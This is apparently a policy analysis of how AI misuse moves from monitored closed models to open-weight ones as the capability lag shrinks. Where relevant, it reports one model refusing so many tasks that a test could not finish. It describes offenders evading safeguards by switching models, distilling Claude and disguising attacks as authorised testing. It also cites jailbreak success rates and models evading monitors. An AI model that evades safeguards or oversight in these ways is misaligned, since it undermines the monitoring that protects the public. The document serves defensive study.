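The other explanation is that offenders went elsewhere, and Z.AI's behaviour supports this too. The safeguards protected Fable, but Z.AI's employees continued the distillation by switching to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's leading model. Anthropic says they switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

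The effect on visibility depends on where offenders go. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help. Short of stopping the work, this is the best result a developer can hope for, because the researcher was limited to weaker models and Anthropic could still see the work. The platform for life-science researchers, by contrast, began using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude refused. Anthropic could no longer see those requests, although the competitor might.

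Anthropic can see offenders move to its weaker models and can sometimes infer a move to a competitor, but it can't rule out that hackers who avoided Fable turned to self-hosting. Google Threat Intelligence Group had similarly limited visibility when it found that criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Judging by the exploit's code, Google is highly confident that they developed it with an AI model, but doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The criminals could have used another company's closed model or an open-weight one.

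Chance could also explain part of the absence. Fable 5 came out partway through the period, and only selected customers had access to Mythos. Suppose Fable accounted for a tenth of Claude's use and hackers chose among the models as other customers do. If Anthropic had investigated ten unrelated hacking cases, the chance that none involved Fable would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰). With 100 cases, it would be less than one in 30,000. Anthropic's statement is therefore weak evidence if it covers only the cases in the report, but strong evidence if it covers everything its investigators looked at. Martin notes that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, which would help settle this.

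Whichever explanation is right, the serious offenders whom Anthropic caught were using monitored models, but not the best ones. For them, the relevant gap is between the best open-weight model and the best closed model that will still help them, and it may be small. CAISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as capable in cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, so a hacker still using Opus 4.6 in the summer of 2026 may have gained little capability by choosing it over GLM-5.2.

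Distillation could narrow the gap further. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a campaign by Alibaba, which used the results to train its Qwen models. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, but Anthropic found that such a model can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject.

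New closed models can widen their lead over open-weight models again. By August 2026, Anthropic was offering Opus 5, and a reseller's customer was already using it for the poxvirus application. But if developers protect each new model as strictly as Fable, hackers will gain little by staying on closed models. The most serious misuse will remain on monitored models only as long as developers sell models that are better than the open-weight ones and have safeguards loose enough to allow misuse.

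## The view that lost visibility can be offset

Some people argue that frontier developers could lose sight of most misuse without much extra harm, if defenders prepared in time and other observers took over some of the monitoring. They usually accept that dangerous abilities will reach models nobody monitors. But they point out that defenders have some months before that happens, and that many attacks leave traces with victims, hosts or suppliers regardless of which model the attacker used.

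### The preparation window

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has the same abilities without the same safeguards. From its tests, AISI estimates that the lag was only a few months in 2026, so defenders have to start preparing as soon as a closed model shows a new ability, or sooner.

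In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner built a strategy around this interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards. Toner agrees that a single AI-aided attack could be catastrophic, but thinks indefinite restriction would fail. A government can follow the most advanced systems by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to stop a fixed ability from spreading, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year, because the ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a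 large enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay notes that governments could enforce the rules only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. By contrast, anyone who has an AI model's weight file can copy it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more companies learn to build it, and that society should also work on reducing the harm from whatever has spread.

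For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching critical infrastructure operators what to expect, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers get those abilities, and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as illustrations and says she is an expert in neither field. Most of these measures can make up for lost visibility because they would help even if nobody learned which model an attacker had used.

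Earlier forecasts and later open-weight releases can both give defenders more time. If a new ability appears in a closed model in April and in an open-weight one in September, defenders have five months to prepare, but a reliable forecast in January would give them eight. Toner therefore values trials in which companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Developers can also delay publishing their weights, as Z.AI planned to do for two weeks with GLM-5.3. If Z.AI kept to that plan, and if Lambert is right that the model matched Mythos, defenders had a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, and the delay accounted for about a tenth of that time.

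Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Overhauling the security of power companies and hospitals could also take too long.

### How abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the theory behind this strategy. In their model, the performance p of an AI model depends on the money i that a developer invests in computing power for training:

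p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

As compute efficiency improves, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the richest developers stay ahead and tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues call the time between discovery and spread to malicious actors a critical period, and want governments to use it.

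Suppose the leading developer spends $1 billion on training a model with a new ability, a smaller developer can afford $10 million, and each dollar buys three times as much every year. The smaller developer needs a hundredfold improvement to match that model, which takes ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. By then, defenders have had about four years to prepare. They also have far better models to work with, because the leader's $1 billion now buys what $100 billion would have bought at the start.

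The basic model is better at explaining why closed AI models stay ahead than at predicting for how long. It assumes that everyone trains their own AI models, so real windows are much shorter than it predicts. As Pilz and colleagues note, a rich developer that publishes its weights spares everyone else the cost of training, and a thief who steals a closed model's weights avoids that cost too. The window then lasts only until one well-funded developer catches up and publishes its weights.

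A lead also doesn't guarantee that defenders can use it. Better models may not help where attack is much easier than defence, which Pilz and colleagues think may be true of biotechnology. The lead shrinks as an ability approaches a ceiling, although a rich developer could still run many more copies of its model than an attacker could. Some defences also need permissions that people may not want to give. For example, an AI system that protects people from manipulation may have to read their private messages.

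### Finding flaws outruns fixing them

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched together with Mythos, tests whether defenders can use a window in practice. Partner organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic scans open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet runs on. Claude identifies possible flaws, then six outside security firms try to reproduce them and write reports on the real ones. Anthropic also sends some unchecked findings directly to the people who maintain each project, who then have to write and release a fix for any real flaw.

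Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) gives the counts for open-source software. The May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted on Openwall (2026), an open-source security site.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

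Over these five months, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The rates are rough because Anthropic discovered in the autumn that it had counted many flaws more than once. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell in November as a result.

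Maintainers aren't the only bottleneck. By November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and the security firms had checked one in six. They judged 6,009 of those (94%) to be real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

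Mythos' window had probably closed before most of this work was done. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures around the time Z.AI was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. The dashboard then listed 421 patches from 26,153 candidates, under 2%, while Anthropic's more detailed ledger showed only 202. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had also said that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that something about the data seemed "fishy".

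The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos, one of which was a real vulnerability. Anthropic may also be unaware of some patches. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Those fixes are good for the projects, but they also show that other people find the same flaws independently, and attackers can too.

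Large companies do much better at fixing flaws. According to Anthropic's first update on Glasswing, a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A few months' warning is therefore very useful to a software company with paid security staff and much less useful to volunteers who maintain a small project. Attackers can choose the weaker target, and large companies' products often contain the volunteers' code.

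### Companies that could take over the watching

Inference hosts are the closest substitute for frontier developers because they could keep their own logs, but many promise not to. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, report that a number of providers were breaking that promise, and that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, delisted 125 zero-retention services. Some hosts therefore have records that their customers don't know about. These records help investigators only if someone searches them for misuse, and the embarrassment will probably lead hosts to delete more. An offender can also move to another host with the same open-weight model if the first monitors too closely.

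Cloud companies that rent out chips know which customers are paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but don't normally look at what they run. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies should check their customers' identities, look for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. As an example of a cloud company cutting off a customer, Pilz and colleagues mention that Amazon's AWS stopped serving the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

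Such checks would work best against large operations, because someone who rents eight chips for a weekend looks like any small start-up. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that several kinds of harmful campaign need only modest computing power. It covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on their own cheap hardware, where no cloud company can see the activity.

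Chip makers know even less, since they see the first buyer but may not know who ends up with the chip. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with large-scale chip smuggling but doesn't prove it. Governments that can't trace $3 billion of servers are unlikely to notice one offender's purchase. Toner considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can train the most advanced models.

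Foreign developers can watch their own services, and Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that it takes hacking seriously. Z.AI helped write a general framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 itself. In the same article, Graham Webster of Stanford says that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A Chinese developer's reviewers may therefore look for different things.

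Suppliers of laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA may also be able to spot someone trying to make a biological weapon, since he needs materials whichever model gave him the instructions. Toner recommends screening DNA orders, as do Pilz and colleagues. The records belong to the supplier, and a buyer could avoid the check by finding a supplier that doesn't screen. Hackers and fraudsters rarely have to order anything so distinctive.

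### Traces of the attack itself

After a break-in, investigators can look for signs of AI in the malware and in the victim's system logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of LAMEHUG, malware that requests new code from a language model during the attack. Commands that arrive faster than a person could type are another sign. Occasionally investigators get into the attacker's machines. Gambit Security found one attacker's project files and his instructions to Claude Code this way. Check Point Research used exposed documents and code to reconstruct how AI had helped develop the VoidLink malware.

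Forensics works as well against a self-hosted model as against a closed one, but usually shows less than a developer's logs. Code that a model wrote may look like code that a person wrote, and a patient attacker can slow the model down. Wehner expects models to get better at hiding their own traces, and cites research in which models evaded monitoring and defence systems. The forensic data also stays with the victim and perhaps the firm it hired to investigate, and most victims don't publish it.

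Decoy servers, or honeypots, are machines that defenders set up for attackers to break into. A decoy designed for AI agents could reveal what is attacking and its goal by including text that a person would ignore but an agent would act on. Wehner thinks such decoys could become a durable source of detailed evidence. The defender who runs one owns all the data and can share it without anyone's permission. But decoys mainly attract attackers who scan the internet for easy targets. Spies who want one ministry's documents have no reason to break into a decoy, and attackers could train or instruct their agents to recognise one.

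Researchers also read the underground forums where criminals trade tools and advice. The posts show what is for sale and what buyers will pay, including for jailbroken models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed. One study of conversations from the first seven months of 2025 found criminals debating which models to adopt and mostly doubting that AI was useful for attacks. That finding is probably out of date. Forum posts rarely concern a specific attack, and many of the tools for sale are worthless. The most capable groups don't discuss their methods there, and others could move to private channels.

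Other evidence shows what attackers could do. Testers can measure models in simulated networks or study free hacking tools such as HexStrike-AI, which criminals have used in real attacks. Wehner is more optimistic about this kind of evidence, although the best models solve new tests quickly and simulated networks are easier to attack than defended ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls for better tools for tracing where open-weight models spread and how people modify them. For example, anyone can count the thousands of published text models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed, but download counts don't show what users did with them.

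### Counting victims and incidents

Observers who can't tell which model an attacker used can still check whether attacks are increasing. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5.

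Polls don't depend on any AI company's logs, and they can count victims who never reported the crime. But they can miss sizeable increases. If each poll had asked 1,000 people and 10% had reported an incident in the first, the share in the second would have had to reach nearly 13% for the rise to stand out from chance, so a one-fifth increase in victims could go unnoticed. Polls can also miss the many serious attacks that hit companies, whose customers may not find out for months. Epoch AI had published the result by 8 October, before the wave of serious software flaws later that month.

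Company data gives a different picture but also has gaps. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites this year's Verizon breach report, which covers more than 31,000 incidents and finds that attackers now most often get in by exploiting software flaws. This is consistent with attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws, but doesn't show that they did.

The public list *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) includes only attacks in which someone reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. It lists 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. In 79 of the 2026 cases, the AI reportedly carried out attack work itself, up from 13 in 2025. The list gives the model for only 119 of the 289 cases since 2023.

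The list's compilers warn that they count published reports, so the increase could partly reflect more interest in the subject. The list also depends on the logs whose loss it might help to offset, because some of the best-documented cases come from AI developers who caught their own users. If attackers moved to self-hosted models, confirmed cases could fall while attacks rose.

### Sharing what each observer knows

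Suppose an attacker rents chips under a false name, runs an open-weight model on them and breaks into a hospital. The cloud company has a payment record, the hospital has a log of commands entered improbably fast, and a researcher has seen someone offering the hospital's passwords on a forum. Each would learn much more by seeing what the other two have.

Wehner proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to combine such evidence from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies that run infrastructure for AI agents. He models it on the Global Signal Exchange, which pools signs of online fraud. Within Google, analysts already do something similar by comparing Gemini's logs with malware from real attacks. Wehner also wants governments to collect their own evidence, because companies share what they know only when it suits them. He wants public and charitable funders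 to pay for research on AI forensics.

An exchange can pool only what somebody recorded, and for self-hosted models the records will usually lack the attacker's instructions. Governments could also do less with the evidence about these models. Wehner suggests that if the evidence showed one model had been used in many attacks, a government could order its developer to add safeguards, but that would work only for a closed model.

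Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the missing evidence may be in China. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. How much these help with monitoring misuse will depend on what the two governments agree to report. Their clearest common interest is in stopping terrorists and criminals who threaten both of them. Brookings has published a collection of essays on this subject by participants in an unofficial dialogue it has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. State-backed hacking is much harder to address, since neither government is likely to report its own operations. A warning through diplomats may also arrive too late to stop an attack that takes hours, though it could still help find the people responsible.

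### Open models in defenders' hands

Some defenders of open-weight models argue that the models themselves offset some of the harm. Lambert thinks they provide balance between attackers and defenders. He has said that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in danger. By the end of October he was less happy with the word "fine". He now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, though he thinks people will muddle through.

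Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reports. He bases this on his company's use of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to respond to a break-in. Defenders can run such a model on their own machines without sending details of a breach to another company, and no provider can refuse to help them or withdraw the model. Axios reports that in tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

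Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His main reason is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The patching backlog supports his argument. A model that finds flaws for everyone helps attackers immediately, but helps defenders only after someone has written a fix and others have installed it. But when investigators are already dealing with a break-in, as at Hugging Face, the model can help defenders just as quickly.

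SaferAI's tests help explain why the two sides disagree. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Papadatos considers GLM-5.2 more dangerous for this reason, but its lack of refusals also makes it more useful to a security team responding to an attack.

Much of the case that open weights help defenders therefore depends on how badly closed models serve them. If developers could reliably recognise a hospital's security team and give it an unrestricted model, the team would have less need for GLM-5.2, and attackers would gain nothing from the arrangement. This arrangement would still leave out defenders who can't send their data to an American company, or whom American companies won't approve.

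## How far open-weight models trail in the abilities misuse needs

How much offenders lose by leaving monitored models depends on the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's abilities. Testers in 2026 estimated this lag at two to seven months, but they tested different abilities and counted the months differently.

### Tests of hacking

For its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, AISI first tested models on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually take a specialist with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,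 which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether models can carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading hacking model even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test is therefore longer than AISI's headline range.

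AISI treats the simulated network attack as weaker evidence because it has few simulations of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. AISI didn't tune the open-weight models for best performance, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

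CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a different method and also puts the model's hacking ability four months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so it can compare models on one scale even if they took different tests. A gain of 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

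One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. The best closed models were far ahead of GLM-5.2, even though it matched a model only four months older.

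### Measures of general ability

In May 2026, Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, showed that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index for hacking and found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

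In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

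| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
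| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 on 3 December |

### Why the figures don't form a trend

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests on different models, so the longer lag in the October hacking results may not mean that open-weight models fell further behind after July. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

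Results also depend on whether developers could have trained their models on the test questions. On GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on CAISI's own test it scored well below even Opus 4.6. GPQA may be too easy to separate the best models, but estimates of the lag that rely on public tests are probably too short.

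Testers also differ in which closed models they count. Raschka measures the lag only from models that the public can use, which excludes restricted ones such as Mythos Preview. He notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

A small error in a score can also change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, below Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model five months older. But the uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Kimi K2.6 would be weaker than GPT-5, which was eight months older, at the low end and about as good as GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, at the high end.

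The best evidence of a trend comes from testers who repeat their own measurements. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but its scale changed in between. In 2025, Epoch AI described a seven-point difference as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, yet its 2026 table puts those models less than three points apart.

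### Whether an open-weight model has matched the April jump

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that the lag it had measured didn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. The lag is the age of a closed model when an open-weight model matches it, not the time open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model.

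GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits in under five months. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.AI reported 54% on ExploitBench, just below the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview and well above the 41% it measured for GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because Z.AI and CAISI ran the test separately. Scores for GLM-5.2 also differ between CAISI's report, which gives 21%, and a later one it wrote with AISI, which gives 24%.

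Other testers support the result. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic may gain if people see open-weight rivals as dangerous, but not if customers see them as equal to its own models. Ament, Edelman and colleagues also got working Firefox exploits out of GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

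Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is harder to interpret because the result depends on the starting date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before the jump, but starting from October, when Epoch AI published the figure, gives March or April, around the time of the jump.

The evidence that open-weight models have caught up is weaker for long attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed it in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps.

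In these results, Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure. It was about three months behind on the first successful attempt. On average steps, it had only just passed Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It hadn't yet caught up on reliability, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious result in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that K3 can keep a long attack going but had no confirmed successes on a harder set of challenges. GLM-5.3 later did better in Irregular's tests, but AsiaOne reports that it still trails the leading models.

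Closed models also kept improving. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). In August, Z.AI reported ExploitBench scores of 78% for Mythos 5 and 54% for GLM-5.3. Open-weight models had nearly reached the April frontier in one important skill, but closed models had already moved past it.

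### Biology, surveillance and weapons

There is no comparable measurement, in months, of how far open-weight models trail in biology. The closest is SaferAI's finding, reported by The Next Web, that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. CAISI's test with sensitive biological questions doesn't show how far the model trails, because CAISI graded how often GLM-5.2 answered and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct.

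On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 83%, a much smaller gap than in exploit writing. But solving written problems is different from helping a novice grow a virus in a laboratory. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer than four to seven months.

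The lag may vary just as much in other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares how well Kimi K3 and several Claude models find people and guide drones. To find people, the models had to work out where someone took a photograph or where a social media user lived. In the drone test, they wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, and improved it after each of 12 launches.

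| | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph, median error | 385 km | 384 km | 181 km | 37 km |
| Locating a user's home from posts, median error | 26 km | 31 km | 22 km | 20 km |
| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured car | 15% | 5% | 80% | 70% |
| Hitting the same kind of car at road speed | 1.6% | 0% | 47% | 20% |

Kimi K3 is only slightly worse than frontier models at finding someone's home from their posts, but much worse at guiding a drone. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many months Kimi K3 trails in either ability, and it tested the drones only in simulation.

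### What closed models will do for an offender

CAISI switched off closed models' system-level safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, before measuring what the models could do. Ordinary customers can't do this, so an offender cares about the effective lag, which compares what open-weight models can do with what he can get closed models to do.

Suppose closed models reach a hacking score of 60 in March and 70 in May, but safeguards keep offenders from getting more than 60 out of the May model. An open-weight model that scores 60 comes out in July. A tester would say it is 10 points below the best model and four months behind, because a closed model reached 60 in March. But it is already as useful to offenders as any closed model. If the next open-weight model scores 65, it will be more useful to them than any closed model, even though it is still below the frontier.

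Withholding releases has the same effect. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploits, while Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. An offender who couldn't get access to Mythos Preview gained nothing from its lead of almost five months.

GLM-5.3 may have removed the effective lag for some hackers. It reportedly scored 54% on ExploitBench, compared with the 38% CAISI measured for Opus 4.8 with system-level safeguards off. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models.

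The effective lag depends on the offender and the crime. Someone who can disguise an attack as authorised security testing, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did, gets much more out of a closed model than someone who asks openly, so for that person the effective lag stays close to the measured one. It also stays close for crimes that closed models rarely refuse to help with, such as writing scam messages.

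### Why a steady lag doesn't keep dangerous abilities out of reach

Even if open-weight models never caught up with closed ones, they would still pass every fixed threshold of ability. If they always trail by five months, an offender who needs a certain level of ability can get it from an open-weight model five months after it first appears in a closed one.

Suppose the best closed model scores 40 today and gains two points a month, while the best open-weight model is five months behind, at 30. If a crime requires a model that scores 60, closed models reach that score in month 10 and open-weight models in month 15. From then on, an offender no longer needs a closed model for this crime, even though closed models are still 10 points ahead.

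Some thresholds rise over time, because attacks require more ability when defenders fix flaws and monitor their networks better. If the score required in the example rises by one point a month, closed models reach it in month 20 and open-weight ones in month 30, so the interval doubles from five months to ten. If it rises by two points a month, neither ever reaches it. Hacking a well-defended company fits this pattern better than writing a convincing scam or finding a stranger's home, where the target may do little to improve its defences.

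Anthropic's tests suggest that open-weight models are already good enough to be useful for some tasks. Anthropic reports that models well short of the frontier will have military and intelligence uses. Kimi K3 was ten times less accurate than Mythos Preview at working out where photographs were taken, but its median error of 385 km was much smaller than the 1,714 km of mid-ranked players in a similar geography game. An offender who only needs to know which part of a country someone is in may not need a more accurate model.

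Smaller models also reach these thresholds, but later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. So when the largest open-weight models trail by four months, the lag can be much longer for an offender with only a home computer.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

The most direct attempt to slow Chinese developers is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in such data centres abroad without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

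Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, each two months behind the frontier at release. The lag then grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows from two months to 14 and averages eight. Less computing power would probably also make each model weaker.

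The effect could be smaller. The lag AISI estimated had shortened despite any shortage of chips and data in China. Pukar Hamal of the company SecurityPal AI had said in June 2026 that China lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Other developers could also fill the gap between Moonshot's releases, though the rule affects them too. Even if all Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, Amazon's Ergo would still be about six months behind in general ability, so the general lag could grow much beyond that only if American open-weight developers also slowed down.

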